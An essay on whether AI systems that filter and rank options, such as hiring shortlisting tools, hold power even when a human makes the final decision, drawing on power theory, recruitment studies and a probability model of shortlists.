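# Does a human's final decision remove the power of AI systems that select the options?

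## The stages of a decision and what power means here

Before a person makes a decision, an AI system has often removed some of the alternatives, ranked the rest, and attached scores or short descriptions. Employers screen job applicants this way, and some American judges see a computed risk score before they rule on bail. Policymakers tend to prefer this arrangement to full automation because the software assists and a person makes the final decision. Critics answer that whoever determines what reaches that person has already exercised power over the outcome, and that the final decision does not remove that power.

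For example, a company might receive a hundred applications for one job. An AI system reads them and passes five to a recruiter, who considers them and picks one. The recruiter is the chooser, the person who makes the final decision. The AI system is the upstream system, because it acts on the alternatives before the chooser sees them. The five applications are the option set, which contains only the alternatives presented to the chooser. The best candidate may be one of the other ninety-five applicants, but the recruiter does not know their names.

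### From criteria to job offer

A decision of this kind has six stages.

| Stage | What happens | Who performs it at the company |
|---|---|---|
| Setting the criteria | Someone fixes what counts as a good candidate and turns it into rules, questions and weights | The hiring manager, with the vendor that configures the system |
| Gathering candidates | People learn of the vacancy and 100 apply | The company's staff, through an advertisement |
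| Filtering | 95 applications drop out | The system |
| Ranking and describing | The remaining five get an order, scores and short summaries | The system |
| Choosing | One of the five gets the job | The recruiter |
| Carrying out | The offer and the rejections go out | The company's staff |

*From Matching Models to Recruiting Agents* (2026), a review of AI recruitment systems, distinguishes filtering from ranking. A filter enforces conditions such as a work permit or a minimum credential, and ranking then orders the remaining candidates. Filtering removes alternatives so that the chooser never sees them, while ranking orders or scores alternatives that all remain available to her. A ranking with a cut-off is therefore a filter for everyone below the line. The company's system uses such a cut-off, scoring all hundred applications and forwarding the top five.

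Employers divide the work in many ways. *Transparency as Answerability* (Brännström, Xanthopoulou and Jiang, 2026) mapped how a municipality fills senior posts, as part of assessing an AI tool before it was installed. People did almost all the work, using criteria fixed in a written requirement profile. Candidates submitted CVs through tracking software. The recruiters and the hiring manager scored them separately on a four-grade scale, then met to draw up the shortlist. An outside firm ran personality tests, a recruiter held the interviews, and reference checks followed. The hiring manager then made the final selection on the recruiters' recommendation.

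The AI tool drops applicants who miss a hard requirement, interviews the rest by chat, scores their answers and returns a ranked list. Brännström and colleagues worked out on paper three ways to fit it into a hiring process. In the lightest version, the tool replaces only the intake and the check on hard requirements, and people assess everyone who passes. In the middle version, its scores also replace the separate scores of the recruiters and the hiring manager. They still hold the shortlist meeting, but nobody there has assessed the candidates beforehand, so the natural thing to discuss is the tool's ranking. The full version has no meeting, and candidates who score below a threshold leave the process without any human assessor having seen them. The software is the same in all three versions, and the hiring manager always makes the final selection.

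The company with a hundred applicants resembles the full version. *Transparent Information Flow Modeling for Role-Aware AI Act Assessment* (2026) makes a similar comparison for high-volume hiring and concludes that choosing from a list produced by automation alone limits recruiters' agency, meaning their capacity to act on their own reasons and achieve their aims. Such results describe who can reach which candidates and information in a model of the process, not how recruiters behave when they use the tools.

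Interviews are more informative for that. For *Resume-ing Control*, Surati, Bellini and Black (2026) interviewed 22 recruiting professionals in the United States in late 2025 and found them using generative AI for tasks in which they did not think it decided anything. One director of recruitment has Google's Gemini transcribe his conversations with hiring managers and turn them into themes, questions and scoring rubrics for interviews. He also says that his team does not use AI for "real decisions". Another recruiter has ChatGPT write the search strings she uses to find candidates. A third sees no need to double-check whom her screening tool has filtered out. A fourth puts AI summaries of his interviews into the file for the hiring manager and says that people very rarely go back to the transcript. Surati and colleagues call the AI an "invisible architect" of the process. The sample is small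 and the recruiters described their own habits from memory, so the study does not show how common any of this is. It does show that software can take part in every stage before the choice while a human still makes the final decision.

Automation researchers have a scale for such divisions of labour. *Discovering the Sweet Spot of Human-Computer Configurations* (2019) adapts a ten-level version from Parasuraman and colleagues. At the first level the human does everything, and at the tenth the computer acts and ignores the human. At the third, the computer "narrows the selection down to a few". The recruiter with five applications is at this level, near the manual end. That placement is correct, but the scale does not measure the size of the cut, so reducing eight applicants to five and reducing a hundred to five both count as level three. How much the cut determines the recruiter's decision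 depends on its size and on how closely the system's criteria match the recruiter's.

*The Responsibility Quantification (ResQu) Model of Human Interaction with Automation* (2018) also does not account for cases like this one. It divides the work into acquiring information, analysing it, selecting an action and implementing the action. It treats selection as a choice from a finite set of alternatives, but a filter has already removed options by the time that set exists.

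### Power to and power over

People who disagree about whether a shortlisting tool has power may mean different things by the word. The philosopher Seth Lazar (2024), in *Automatic Authorities*, separates two senses of it. One is "power to", the ability of a person or group to bring things about. AI clearly increases this ability. Filatova and Zelenchuk (2025), in *AI-Driven Decision-Making System for Hiring Process*, tested their own hiring assistant on 64 applicants for one programming job and report 1.70 hours per qualified candidate, compared with 3.33 for an experienced recruiter. A single test by a tool's developers is limited evidence, but it is unsurprising that a recruiter can get through more applications with such a tool.

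"Power over" is a relation between two parties. At a minimum, Alice has power over Bob if she can get him to do things that he would not otherwise do. Lazar's *Lecture I* (2024) defines it more fully as the ability to shape others' prospects, options and attitudes, where attitudes means beliefs and desires. His *Legitimacy, Authority, and Democratic Duties of Explanation* (2022) adds the condition that the other party cannot do the same in return. Lazar grants that some would reject this condition, but it marks a real difference between recruiters. A recruiter who writes the filter's rules herself and can change them controls the filter at least as much as it constrains her, whereas one who receives five names from a system that another department bought and a vendor configured has no such control.

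Power over a person is not necessarily wrong. Lazar points out that it can protect the weak from the strong. Few people would object to a filter that removes applicants who lack a legally required licence, even though it narrows the recruiter's options.

The same philosopher lists three ways of exercising power over someone, and the hiring example involves all of them. One can act directly on a person's interests, making her life go better or worse. Public agencies do this when they use a model to help allocate housing or visas, and the company's system does it when it drops ninety-five applicants. One can also change a person's options. An image generator that will not draw celebrities takes an option away from its user, and the company's system takes options away from the recruiter, who cannot hire an applicant whose file never arrived. Software can add options too, as when a social network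 shows someone a job advertisement that she would not have found. Finally, one can influence a person's beliefs and desires. Digital platforms did this during the COVID-19 pandemic when they chose which health information to show and in what order. A two-line summary that calls one of the five candidates a natural leader also influences the recruiter this way, even though the recruiter can still choose any of the five.

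These examples involve two sets of people. The system changes the applicants' prospects, and it changes the recruiter's options and beliefs. Lazar's account of decision-support tools mainly concerns people in the applicants' position. He holds that an organisation that allocates resources with such a tool exercises power over the people who gain or lose by the allocation. The dispute about final decisions is largely about the further claim that the tool also gives someone power over the recruiter. However that dispute is settled, the recruiter's choice among the five does not change what the system did to the other ninety-five applicants.

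Lazar also gives three measures of power. One is degree, which is how substantial and robust the effects on a person are. Deciding whether someone lives or dies is at the high end, and choosing which advertisements she sees is near the low end. A bank has a higher degree of power over someone leasing a car when software disables the car after a missed payment than it had when it relied on slow and unreliable debt collection.

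Scope is how much of a person's life or choices the power affects. A tool that only checks work permits has narrow scope over a recruiter. One that drafts the criteria, writes the interview questions, scores the answers and summarises them has wide scope, even if she can overrule it each time.

Concentration depends on how many people one party has power over. Lazar's example is COMPAS, a program that predicts whether a defendant will reoffend and informs bail decisions in American courts. The chief executive of the company behind it can affect thousands of cases across many jurisdictions by preferring one understanding of fairness to another. Previously, an individual could do that only through legislatures and courts. Small effects also add up. Someone who can sway each voter in an evenly divided electorate by a fraction of a per cent has a great deal of power over the result, despite having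 almost none over any one voter. A vendor whose filter slightly skews each shortlist at a thousand employers would be in a similar position.

Part of this theory comes from a different kind of case. *Lecture I* is mainly about "algorithmic intermediaries", the systems through which people communicate and deal with one another, and it excludes tools that merely inform a judge's bail decision from that class. A screening tool is harder to classify because it analyses, like a bail score, but also determines which applicants reach the recruiter. The phrase "the system's power" is shorthand for now. Lazar usually means the power of those who design or deploy the system, although he allows that a system may itself hold power under some conditions.

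### Three claims in one sentence

Someone who says that a human makes the final decision may be claiming that the human chose freely, that the human is responsible for the result, or that the system had no power over it. Filatova and Zelenchuk write that their assistant keeps a human decision-maker "as the final authority", which identifies who gives final approval but doesn't settle any of the three claims. One recruiter whom Surati and colleagues interviewed did not separate these claims. She moves candidates whom an AI agent has approved to the next interview "almost blindly", but she still feels in control because "I am still the responsible one" and, she says, the bot does only what she tells it.

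Suppose the company's recruiter reads all five applications carefully, under no pressure, and hires Dana for reasons the recruiter can state. The recruiter chose freely, and she is responsible for the choice because her employer gave her the decision and she will answer for it. Now suppose the vendor had weighted the criteria a little differently and Dana had ranked sixth, missing the shortlist. The recruiter would have hired someone else, just as freely and with the same responsibility. The system affected whom she hired by shaping her options, and on Lazar's definition that is power over her. So the system can have power over the recruiter even when she chooses freely and is responsible for her choice. Someone with a narrower definition of power, which requires an intention to steer her, could reject this conclusion.

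Freedom can also fail where no system has any power, as when a manager orders the recruiter to hire his nephew. And responsibility may weaken while the choice looks unchanged. For each way of connecting the municipality's tool, Brännström and colleagues asked whether hiring managers could tell if they were able to take responsibility for the decision, given how it was reached. In the existing process and in the lightest integration, both the design of the process and the information from particular cases supported an answer. In the middle version, where the hiring manager still makes the final selection exactly as before, the design still supported an answer, but the information from particular cases supported only part of one.

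### The main positions

One view is that an AI system that selects the options only advises, because a person who can refuse every suggestion holds all the power. The opposing view is that controlling what comes up for decision is itself a form of power, and the person's freedom to make the final choice does not remove it. An intermediate view is that every choice has some structure that the chooser did not make, so free human agency and algorithmic structuring can coexist.

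People also disagree about whose power it would be. Some regard the system as a tool and attribute any power to the people who design, configure or deploy it. Others think a system can hold power itself if it learns its own rules and its makers can't effectively control it. Social theorists sometimes locate power in structures such as norms, incentives and institutions, which no single person directs. Lazar accepts that structures give some people power over others, but he uses the word "power" only for what agents do.

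## The argument that selecting the options is a form of power

Critics who think that a human's final decision settles little usually rely on an argument of this form:

1. Whoever can change an outcome by changing the option set, or its presentation, has power over that outcome.
2. Upstream systems can change outcomes in this way.
3. A final choice operates only on the alternatives presented.
4. Therefore the final choice does not remove the power.

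The argument leaves open whether the power belongs to the system or to the people behind it. In the hiring example, the outcome is who gets the job, which is settled only after the recruiter chooses. If changing the shortlist changes who gets the job, it does so even though she chose freely in between. So the first two premises are enough for the conclusion. The third explains why we would expect the second to be true, since a recruiter is unlikely to hire someone whose file she never sees. In cases where the third premise is false, the second may be false too.

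### Where the first premise comes from

The first premise grew out of a dispute about whether small elites governed the United States and its cities. In the 1950s the sociologist C. Wright Mills claimed that one governed the country, and Floyd Hunter made a similar claim about one large city. The political scientist Robert Dahl objected that neither had examined a range of actual decisions, and in *Who Governs?* (1961) he did so for New Haven, looking at urban redevelopment, public education and party nominations. For each decision he recorded who had proposed the alternative that was adopted, who had vetoed someone else's, and whose proposals had failed. He counted the people with the largest share of the successes as the most influential. These people differed across the three areas, so Dahl concluded that no single elite governed the city, a position known as pluralism. Lukes (2005), in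 *Power*, calls this the one-dimensional view, on which power means prevailing in open decisions where people's stated preferences conflict.

If we applied Dahl's method to the company with a hundred applicants, we would attribute all the power to the recruiter, because she proposed Dana, nobody opposed her, and the vendor that configured the filter took no part in the decision.

Peter Bachrach and Morton Baratz objected to this way of counting in *Two Faces of Power* (1962). They argued that people also exercise power when they sustain values and procedures that keep an issue from coming up. This is agenda-setting power, and they later called its exercise "nondecision-making". One of their examples comes from Dahl's book. The mayor of New Haven was skilled at estimating what a body called the CAC would support, and the CAC never vetoed his proposals. Dahl took this as evidence that the CAC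 was virtually powerless. Bachrach and Baratz replied that it might be so powerful that the mayor never proposed anything it would dislike. The record of proposals and vetoes would be the same in either case.

Lukes added a third dimension in 1974, arguing that someone can also exercise power by shaping what other people want, so that no conflict arises and nobody has a grievance to suppress. For example, a recruiter who has for years seen only graduates of a few universities on her shortlists may come to think that this is what good candidates look like, and then she won't miss the others.

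Baldwin argues in *The Faces of Power Revisited* that Dahl did not overlook agenda control, although histories of this debate often say he did. Baldwin says that Bachrach and Baratz attacked only one of the six measures of influence in Dahl's *Who Governs?*. Dahl's minimal 1957 definition of power, which Lazar also starts from, is getting someone to do what they would not otherwise do. This covers all three dimensions of power, as Lukes has since admitted, although he thinks it is too broad to guide research. The first premise of the argument about AI therefore doesn't depend on a radical theory of power. A vendor that deliberately changed the weights to keep Dana off the shortlist would meet Dahl's definition.

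Bachrach and Baratz support the argument less than their reputation suggests, because *Decisions and Nondecisions* (1963) defines power narrowly. A has power over B only if their values conflict and B complies for fear of a sanction. When B complies without recognising a demand, they call it manipulation, which they treat as a kind of force. They would therefore not have called an unnoticed filter, which involves no threat, an exercise of power. Lazar's account does not require fear of a sanction, and one of his examples is software that controls people by making an unwanted act impossible instead of punishing it. A reader who prefers the narrower definition can substitute "control" for "power" throughout the argument without changing the dispute about final decisions.

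### How much influence counts as power

Taken literally, the first premise implies that almost everyone has power. An employee who mentions the vacancy to a friend changes the set of options, and the friend may get the job. Lukes points out that we all affect each other in countless ways, so a useful concept of power has to pick out the significant effects. Bachrach and Baratz make a similar point about a farmer who sells 0.001 per cent of the wheat supply. If everyone with any effect on a result has power over it, power will always look widely dispersed.

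In 1974 Lukes used harm to test whether an effect was significant, so A had power over B only if A affected B in a way contrary to B's interests. Baldwin notes that Lukes later withdrew this condition because of cases such as teaching, parenting and seat belts. For hiring, he was clearly right to withdraw it, because a filter that gives the recruiter better candidates than she would have found affects whom she hires just as much as a bad one does. It is simpler to treat power as a matter of degree, as Lazar does, and to concede that the employee with a friend has a very small amount of it.

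A harder question is whether someone has power if they can change outcomes but can't control what the new outcomes will be. Suppose the vendor updates its scoring model, and different people get jobs as a result, but nobody at the vendor could have said who. Baldwin thinks that "getting" someone to do something implies a purpose. On that reading, the update was not an exercise of power. Lukes counts changing what someone does as an exercise of power, as well as making them do what one wants. He also allows that those exercising power may be unaware of the effects, provided that they could have found out. On this view, a drug company that sells a dangerous drug has power over its customers even if its scientists never checked whether it was safe, but cigarette companies did not exercise this power before anyone suspected that smoking was harmful. A vendor that could test its filter but hasn't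 resembles the drug company.

The first premise also misses some cases. Two separate checks might each exclude an applicant without a work permit. Neither makes a difference to the result, because the other would still exclude the applicant. Lukes says that power is still at work here, in what he calls the operative sense, because each check is sufficient by itself. This does not damage the argument, which needs only a sufficient condition for power. But a vendor can't show that it lacks power just by pointing out that another filter would have removed the same people.

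### What the systems can change and what the chooser can reach

The second premise is a modest empirical claim. *AI Ethics and Governance in Practice* (Leslie, Rincón and colleagues, 2023), a workbook for civil servants, lists public-sector uses in which software sorts cases before an official acts. Some systems identify suitable sites for housing. Others categorise children as at risk, order patients in emergency rooms, or identify defendants who might suit rehabilitation before a court chooses between rehabilitation and custody. Systems can also rate immigration applications as low, medium or high risk for fraud, and the rating informs how much human oversight each application gets. The rating need not remove any application. If it changes the outcome, it does so by changing which applications officials examine most closely.

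The list describes what the systems are for, not how often they change a result. The premise is only that they can change one, so a single hire that would have gone differently under another setting is enough to make it true for that company. It may be false at another company, because a filter that removes only applicants the recruiter would never have hired doesn't change her decision.

The third premise, that a final choice operates only on what is presented, is false as it stands. A recruiter may be able to read the rejected applications in the tracking software, or may already know a good candidate from an earlier job. A minister who receives three policy options can ask for a fourth. In each case, the chooser can pick something outside the options originally presented.

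In the earlier case, a small change in the weights moves Dana from the shortlist to sixth place. If the recruiter routinely reads the next few files, finds Dana and hires her anyway, the vendor's change makes no difference to who gets the job. The final decision can therefore sometimes limit the power of whoever selects the options.

But it was her search that limited the system's power. A recruiter who chose just as freely and carefully among the five, but read nothing else, would hire someone other than Dana. This supports the conclusion that the final choice does not *by itself* remove the power. A recruiter could also reject the whole list, which is a different kind of check.

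Permission to look at the rejected applications is also of little use without time and information. At ten minutes each, all ninety-five would take almost sixteen hours to read, and the company probably bought the system to avoid that work. She could read only the promising ones, but she would need some way to identify them. If she uses the system, its scores still determine which files she reads. Sampling the files at random would avoid this, but she would probably miss any particular candidate.

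A chooser can limit the power of whoever prepares the options without searching for other options herself. Bachrach and Baratz describe a president who sends Congress only the bills that he expects a majority to like. Congress passes all of them, but that hardly shows that he has power over Congress. Something similar may be true of a vendor that tunes its filter until the recruiter is happy with the lists. But the recruiter formed her preferences partly by looking at earlier lists. If the vendor trains the system on her past choices, those choices give the vendor no information about candidates the system never showed her.

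### Alternatives that nobody sees

Pluralists replied to Bachrach and Baratz that suppressed alternatives cannot be observed. Nelson Polsby argued that infinitely many other things might have happened instead of any given event. A researcher cannot study all of them, and if she picks the ones that seem important to her, she is likely to bias her results. Raymond Wolfinger also saw no way to interpret cases where people behave differently from how a theory predicts they would if left alone, because either someone exercised power over them or the theory was wrong, and he could not tell which.

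Bachrach and Baratz conceded that no one can see a nondecision, but they said a researcher can observe the grievance and the practices that keep it from being raised. They cited a study of a small American town in which the school administrators had serious complaints. The town's leaders held rural values and decided everything unanimously, and the administrators prudently kept quiet. Nobody ever voted their complaints down, but researchers who observed the town in detail could still find them.

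Lukes answers more generally that the difficulty of showing that someone exercised power doesn't mean nobody did. He adds that every claim about power, including Dahl's, involves a claim about what would have happened otherwise. Open conflict merely makes that claim easy to support, because if A and B want different things and A prevails, we already know what B would have done.

Where there is no conflict, power has to be shown by other evidence. Lukes's main example is Matthew Crenson's 1971 study of air pollution in two neighbouring Indiana cities that were equally polluted and had similar populations. East Chicago, which had several steel companies, acted on air pollution in 1949. Gary, which US Steel dominated, waited until 1962. Crenson argued that US Steel's reputation for power kept people from raising the issue, even though the company did almost nothing. He then tested this idea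 using interviews with political leaders in 51 cities and found that the issue tended not to gain much attention where industry had such a reputation.

This is good evidence, but it does not fully answer Wolfinger's doubt, because the two cities differed in other ways, such as the strength of their party organisations. Baldwin adds that Lukes assumes, in parentheses, that cleaner air would not have led to job losses. If jobs would have been lost, some steelworkers may have preferred to keep them, and their silence would need a different explanation.

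Software filters sometimes allow a better test than Crenson could run. An employer that has kept the hundred applications can rerun the filter with a different setting and see who appears, while everything else about the applicants stays the same. If recruiters then choose from the new list, the employer can observe their choices instead of relying on a theory of what they would have done. This answers Wolfinger's objection, at least for that list and those recruiters.

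Rerunning the filter with a different setting answers Polsby less completely. A filter has so many possible settings that almost any system will give a different result under some absurd one. The comparison means more if the alternative setting is one that somebody at the company considered or that the recruiter would have written herself. A vendor may still refuse access to the settings, or the company may have deleted the files. Some systems give different results when run twice on the same input, so a single rerun of them shows little. A rerun also can't include people who never applied.

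The rerun could miss power in Lukes's third dimension, which shapes what people want. If years of shortlists have led the recruiter to want only graduates of a few universities, she might choose the same person from any list, including the full hundred, and the rerun would show no effect. For such cases, Lukes suggests looking at how people behave when the pressure on them lifts, citing the reactions of Czechs in 1968. The nearest equivalent in hiring would be to give the same hundred files to recruiters who had never worked with the system. Different choices would suggest that the system had shaped her preferences, but the other recruiters' own habits could also explain the difference.

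### "The human could have chosen otherwise"

Someone who thinks the human's final decision removes the AI system's power may accept most of this and still object that nobody made the recruiter hire Dana. She could have hired any of the other four candidates.

That is true, but it is weak evidence against power. For Bachrach and Baratz, having a choice is part of what distinguishes being subject to power from being subject to force. A man who hands over his wallet when a robber threatens to kill him has made a choice and could have refused. The recruiter is in a much better position, since nobody threatens her and all five of her options may be good. The example shows only that someone else can have power over the result even when a person could have chosen otherwise.

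The objection also considers only one option set. Whether the recruiter could have picked someone else from the five concerns her freedom within that list. To find out how much power lies in making the list, we have to compare what happens under different lists. In an invented example, a hundred recruiters with the same brief each choose from one shortlist, and a hundred similar recruiters choose from another, drawn from the same applications using slightly different weights.

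| Candidate | Hires from the first shortlist | Hires from the second shortlist |
|---|---|---|
| Dana | 40 | Not listed |
| Eli | 25 | 40 |
| Farah | 20 | 30 |
| Gus | 10 | 15 |
| Hana | 5 | 5 |
| Ivan | Not listed | 10 |

All two hundred recruiters could have chosen otherwise, and their choices did vary. But changing the weights moved forty hires in every hundred from Dana to other people. Two groups of a hundred recruiters given the same list might easily differ by several hires through chance alone, but that is far fewer than the forty seen here.

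*Does the human still make the decision?* is an essay by the pseudonymous writer benjosaur, who works on AI projects in government, where the rules forbid staff from delegating decisions to AI. It opens with a man who sends a birthday message. If a calendar entry reminded him of the birthday, he has done nothing odd, but his friend is appalled to learn that an AI agent told him to send the message. Yet if he had written the same instruction into his calendar himself, the agency would clearly be his own, or at least his past self's. Benjosaur argues that the last step, sending the message, is not the only one that matters, because earlier decisions determine what the last one covers.

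The main example is a public consultation. A government asks for views on a policy and receives thousands of responses, which someone has to label by theme. Often there is no single correct label, and every label loses some information. The labels shape the overall account of public opinion, which affects which policies seem reasonable to the person making the final decision. Steps that involve no such judgement, such as forwarding a report whenever it arrives, may not affect the later decision, but summaries can, because several can be correct and still favour different policies.

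In a footnote, benjosaur adds that a different final policy wouldn't prove that anyone had lost agency, because different officials would also have labelled the responses differently and reached different policies. The proper comparison is between the distribution of outcomes with AI and the distribution without it. A loss of agency implies that these distributions differ, but they could also differ without one.

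The second half of that claim seems right. If a system finds qualified candidates whom tired human screeners overlook, the distribution of hires will change, and recruiters may get more of what they want. The first half is doubtful. If software imitated a department's staff so well that it produced their exact range of policies in the same proportions, the distribution would not change, but the staff would no longer decide anything.

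Comparing outcomes with and without AI shows what its introduction changed, while comparing outcomes under different settings shows how much power comes from controlling those settings. An AI system that perfectly imitated the previous way of selecting options would show no effect in the first comparison but might show a large one in the second, because whoever controls the software could later alter it.

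### Advisers, secretaries and civil servants

The four-step argument applies to people as well as AI systems, because it doesn't require the party selecting the options to be a machine. A secretary who decides which callers reach a manager changes the manager's options. An adviser who reduces twelve policies to three also changes the options of whoever makes the decision, as does a civil servant who reads the consultation responses and groups them into themes. If the argument is right, people in these roles have had this power for as long as anyone has delegated such tasks.

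A minister who used to receive a summary from civil servants, and now receives one from a model, has not lost the power to summarise, because she didn't have it before. The civil servants have lost it, and whoever chooses, configures or instructs the model has gained some of it. This affects how we should read benjosaur's claim that automating the earlier steps takes away part of the final decision. "The human" in the essay's title is a group of people with different jobs, and automation can reduce the group's power while leaving the minister's decision much as it was.

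However, an AI system does change several things, including how varied the slants are. Fifty civil servants who label responses have different habits, so some of their slants cancel out. A single model may apply the same slant to every response, in every consultation where a government uses it. Lazar's point about small effects that add up across many people applies more strongly to such a model than to an office of human readers.

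Vendors can also test how choosers respond, on a scale that no adviser can match. Lazar notes that AI has allowed companies to run massive experiments on how small changes in presentation affect behaviour, and to keep refining the results. A vendor with a thousand customers could test several wordings in a week, while an adviser may take several years to learn which wording her minister likes.

Another difference is whether anyone can give reasons for the selection. Bachrach and Baratz distinguish power from authority. A communication has authority when the recipient finds it reasonable by his own values and thinks that the other party could elaborate the reasons if asked. If he is mistaken about this, they call the authority "false". A minister who accepts an adviser's three options can ask why the other nine were rejected, and the adviser can usually explain. A recruiter who accepts five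 names from an AI system may assume that the vendor has similar reasons. Sometimes it does, as when the system applies a written list of requirements. But if no one can produce more than a score, the list has something like false authority for her.

Human gatekeepers are in one respect harder to check than AI systems. Software can sometimes be run again on the same thousand responses with one assumption changed, if the people who control it keep the inputs and allow the test. Nobody can erase a civil servant's memory of the responses and change one of her assumptions before she reads them again. An AI system may give someone more power over a decision than any secretary had, while making that power easier to measure.

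## Filtering: how much a shortlist decides before anyone chooses

When five applications reach the recruiter, she usually can't tell why the others are missing. Some applicants scored too low, and some scored well but just missed the top five. Others she would have liked never applied, so they are not among the ninety-five who were filtered out. The reason an option is missing affects whether anyone could bring it back.

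### How options drop out

Some options are lost before there is a list to filter. Lima, Grgić-Hlača and Cha (2023), in *Blaming Humans and Machines*, point out that algorithms determine which job postings people see online. A suitable engineer who never sees the posting never becomes a candidate. Similarly, a language model may draft three policies for a minister and never write a fourth that she would have preferred. Nobody can recover these options by searching the rejected files, because the engineer never applied and the fourth policy was never written.

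A threshold removes existing options. *Algorithmic Monocultures in Hiring* (Bommasani, Bana and colleagues, 2026) studied about 4.2 million applications to 1,746 positions that one vendor, pymetrics, screened between 2018 and 2022. Applicants played online games meant to measure traits such as processing speed and willingness to take risks. For each client, pymetrics trained a model to distinguish the game results of at least fifty current employees from random profiles in its database. The model gave every applicant a score between 0 and 1, and a score below 0.5 meant "do not recommend". On average, 41.8 per cent of applications scored below 0.5.

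Bommasani and colleagues treat a score below the threshold as a rejection because the average position drew 2,404 applications, too many for people to review. This is an assumption, because the data do not include the employers' own decisions. Some employers saw applicants sorted into three or five bands instead of a yes or no. In earlier research on jobs with fewer applications, people shortlisted applicants from the bottom half of a ranking between 18 and 31 per cent of the time. A threshold therefore filters applicants out only if the employer rejects those who score below it.

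When a shortlist has a maximum length, an applicant's place on it depends on who else applied. Someone who scores 0.9 passes a threshold of 0.5 but misses a list of five if five other people score 0.91. Thresholds and length limits are often used together. A position with average numbers would still have had about 1,400 applications after the pymetrics threshold, so a person or a system had to cut the list again. The limit may also be informal. Lima and colleagues note that a system that only ranks applicants can still determine whom people evaluate, through who appears on the first few pages of results.

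An option can also be available but missing from the interface. *Who Decides in AI-Mediated Learning?* (Borchers, Viberg and Kizilcec, 2026) describes a student who gets stuck in tutoring software. She can request a hint, try another step, ask the software a question, wait, or give up. The software does not suggest asking her teacher, taking a break or checking a textbook. She can still do these things if she thinks of them, so a missing button removes less than a deleted file. However, she faces the same choice many times, and Borchers and colleagues suggest that small differences in its design could add up to a lasting dependence on the software. They offer this as an illustration and did not measure it in students.

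A recruiter whose software has no screen for rejected applications is in a similar position. The files may still be on a server, but she has to know she can ask for them.

### A model with a hundred applicants

An invented model gives a rough idea of how much a shortlist can determine. A hundred people apply for a job. The system scores each applicant, and the recruiter would assign each her own value if she read the file. Both numbers are equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and 1, and an applicant's score is unrelated to the recruiter's value. The system sends the recruiter the *k* applicants with the highest scores, and she hires the one she values most.

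Since the scores are unrelated to her values, the *k* files are a random sample for her purposes. The largest of *k* random numbers between 0 and 1 averages *k*/(*k* + 1), so with five files she can expect 5/6, or about 0.83.

We can also calculate the average score the system gave the person she hires. From lowest to highest, a hundred random scores have averages of 1/101, 2/101 and so on up to 100/101. She is equally likely to hire any of the top *k*, so the average for her hire is (*n* − (*k* − 1)/2)/(*n* + 1), where *n* is the number of applicants. For five names out of a hundred this is 98/101, or 0.97.

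| Names on the list | Recruiter's expected value | Expected system score of the person hired | Chance that her overall favourite is on the list |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.500 | 0.990 | 1% |
| 5 | 0.833 | 0.970 | 5% |
| 13 | 0.929 | 0.931 | 13% |
| 14 | 0.933 | 0.926 | 14% |
| 50 | 0.980 | 0.748 | 50% |
| 100 | 0.990 | 0.500 | 100% |

If the recruiter reads all hundred files, the person she hires scores an average of 0.99 on her own criterion and 0.50 on the system's, which has no influence. Cutting the list to five raises the average score on the system's criterion to 0.97 and lowers the average on hers by only 0.16. Judging the filter by her satisfaction would therefore badly underestimate its effect. Her favourite among all the applicants reaches her only 5 per cent of the time, and on average she hires roughly her seventeenth favourite, although that person is her first choice among the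 five she sees.

Both expected values describe how the person hired compares with the whole pool, one by her standard and the other by the system's. The hire does better by her standard than by the system's only if the shortlist has at least fourteen names. In general, this happens when (*k* + 1)² exceeds 2(*n* + 1), so the shortlist she needs grows much more slowly than the pool. With a thousand applicants, 44 names would be enough.

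The five-name list may not harm the recruiter. If she has time for only five files and draws them at random, she can expect to hire someone she scores at 0.83, the same as with the filter. But the filter raises the system score of the person hired from 0.50 to 0.97.

The difference between power and harm is even clearer if the two rankings agree. The filter then does her no harm, because her favourite is always at the top of the list and she gets 0.99, exactly as if she had read everything. Yet whoever controls the scoring still has a great deal of power over whom she hires. Replacing the score with one unrelated to her values would reduce her result to 0.83. A score that reversed her ranking would leave her with the five applicants she likes least, the best of whom is worth about 0.05.

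### When the system can predict the choice

So far, the system has shown the recruiter its highest-scoring applicants, regardless of her preferences. Suppose instead that the vendor knows how she would rank the applicants, must show her five, and wants her to hire the one with the highest system score. It can list that applicant with four others she likes less. She then picks the best of the five by her own standard and hires the person the vendor wanted.

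The method works in 96 per cent of cases. It fails only if the system's top applicant is one of the four people she likes least, because then there aren't four worse names to add. In those cases, the vendor can do the same with its highest-scoring applicant among the other ninety-six. The expected value of her hire is 52.5/101, or about 0.52, which is hardly better than hiring someone at random.

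Economists have studied shortlists made by people. In *On the rule of k names*, Barberà and Coelho (2004) analyse procedures in which one party lists a fixed number of candidates and another appoints one of them. Institutions have used such procedures to choose Catholic bishops and the rectors of Brazilian universities. American civil service law had a version that resembles automated screening. Examiners gave applicants numerical scores, and a manager had to hire one of the top three. In *Balancing the power to appoint officers* (2017), Barberà and Coelho note that the length of the list divides the power between the two parties, from a list of one, which gives the proposers all of it, to a list of every candidate, which gives it all to the chooser.

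Their introductory example has four candidates. The proposer ranks them *a*, *b*, *c*, *d*, and the chooser ranks them *c*, *b*, *a*, *d*. If the proposer must list two names, it lists *a* and *d*, and the chooser takes *a*, her third choice. Both rank *d* last, but *d* is useful to the proposer because without it, any two-name list would include *b* or *c*, and the proposer could do no better than *b*. If the list must have three names, it has to include *b* or *c* even with *d* in the pool, so the proposer lists *a*, *b* and *d*, and the chooser takes *b*.

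Barberà and Coelho show that, for a chooser, receiving a list of *k* names is equivalent to vetoing *k* − 1 candidates and letting the proposer pick from the rest. In the hiring model, receiving five names from a pool of a hundred is therefore equivalent to vetoing four candidates. The recruiter's expected result improves only slowly as the list gets longer. She would need 69 names from a vendor that exploited her preferences to do as well, on average, as she would with five names chosen without regard to them.

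The chooser does better if she can make a credible threat. In the example with two names, she could announce that she will appoint *d* if the list is *a* and *d*. If the proposer believes her, it does better to list *a* and *b*, and she gets *b*. Appointing *d* would hurt her too, so the threat is more believable when she and the proposer deal with each other repeatedly, as a recruiter and a vendor may.

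This variant requires a vendor that favours one applicant and can predict whom the recruiter will like. The prediction can be rough, since it is usually easy to find four applicants whom a recruiter will like less than a strong one. It is less certain that a vendor would have a reason to favour anyone, because vendors normally want satisfied customers and gain nothing from a particular hire. A platform that earned more from some candidates than from others would have such a reason.

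### What the model leaves out

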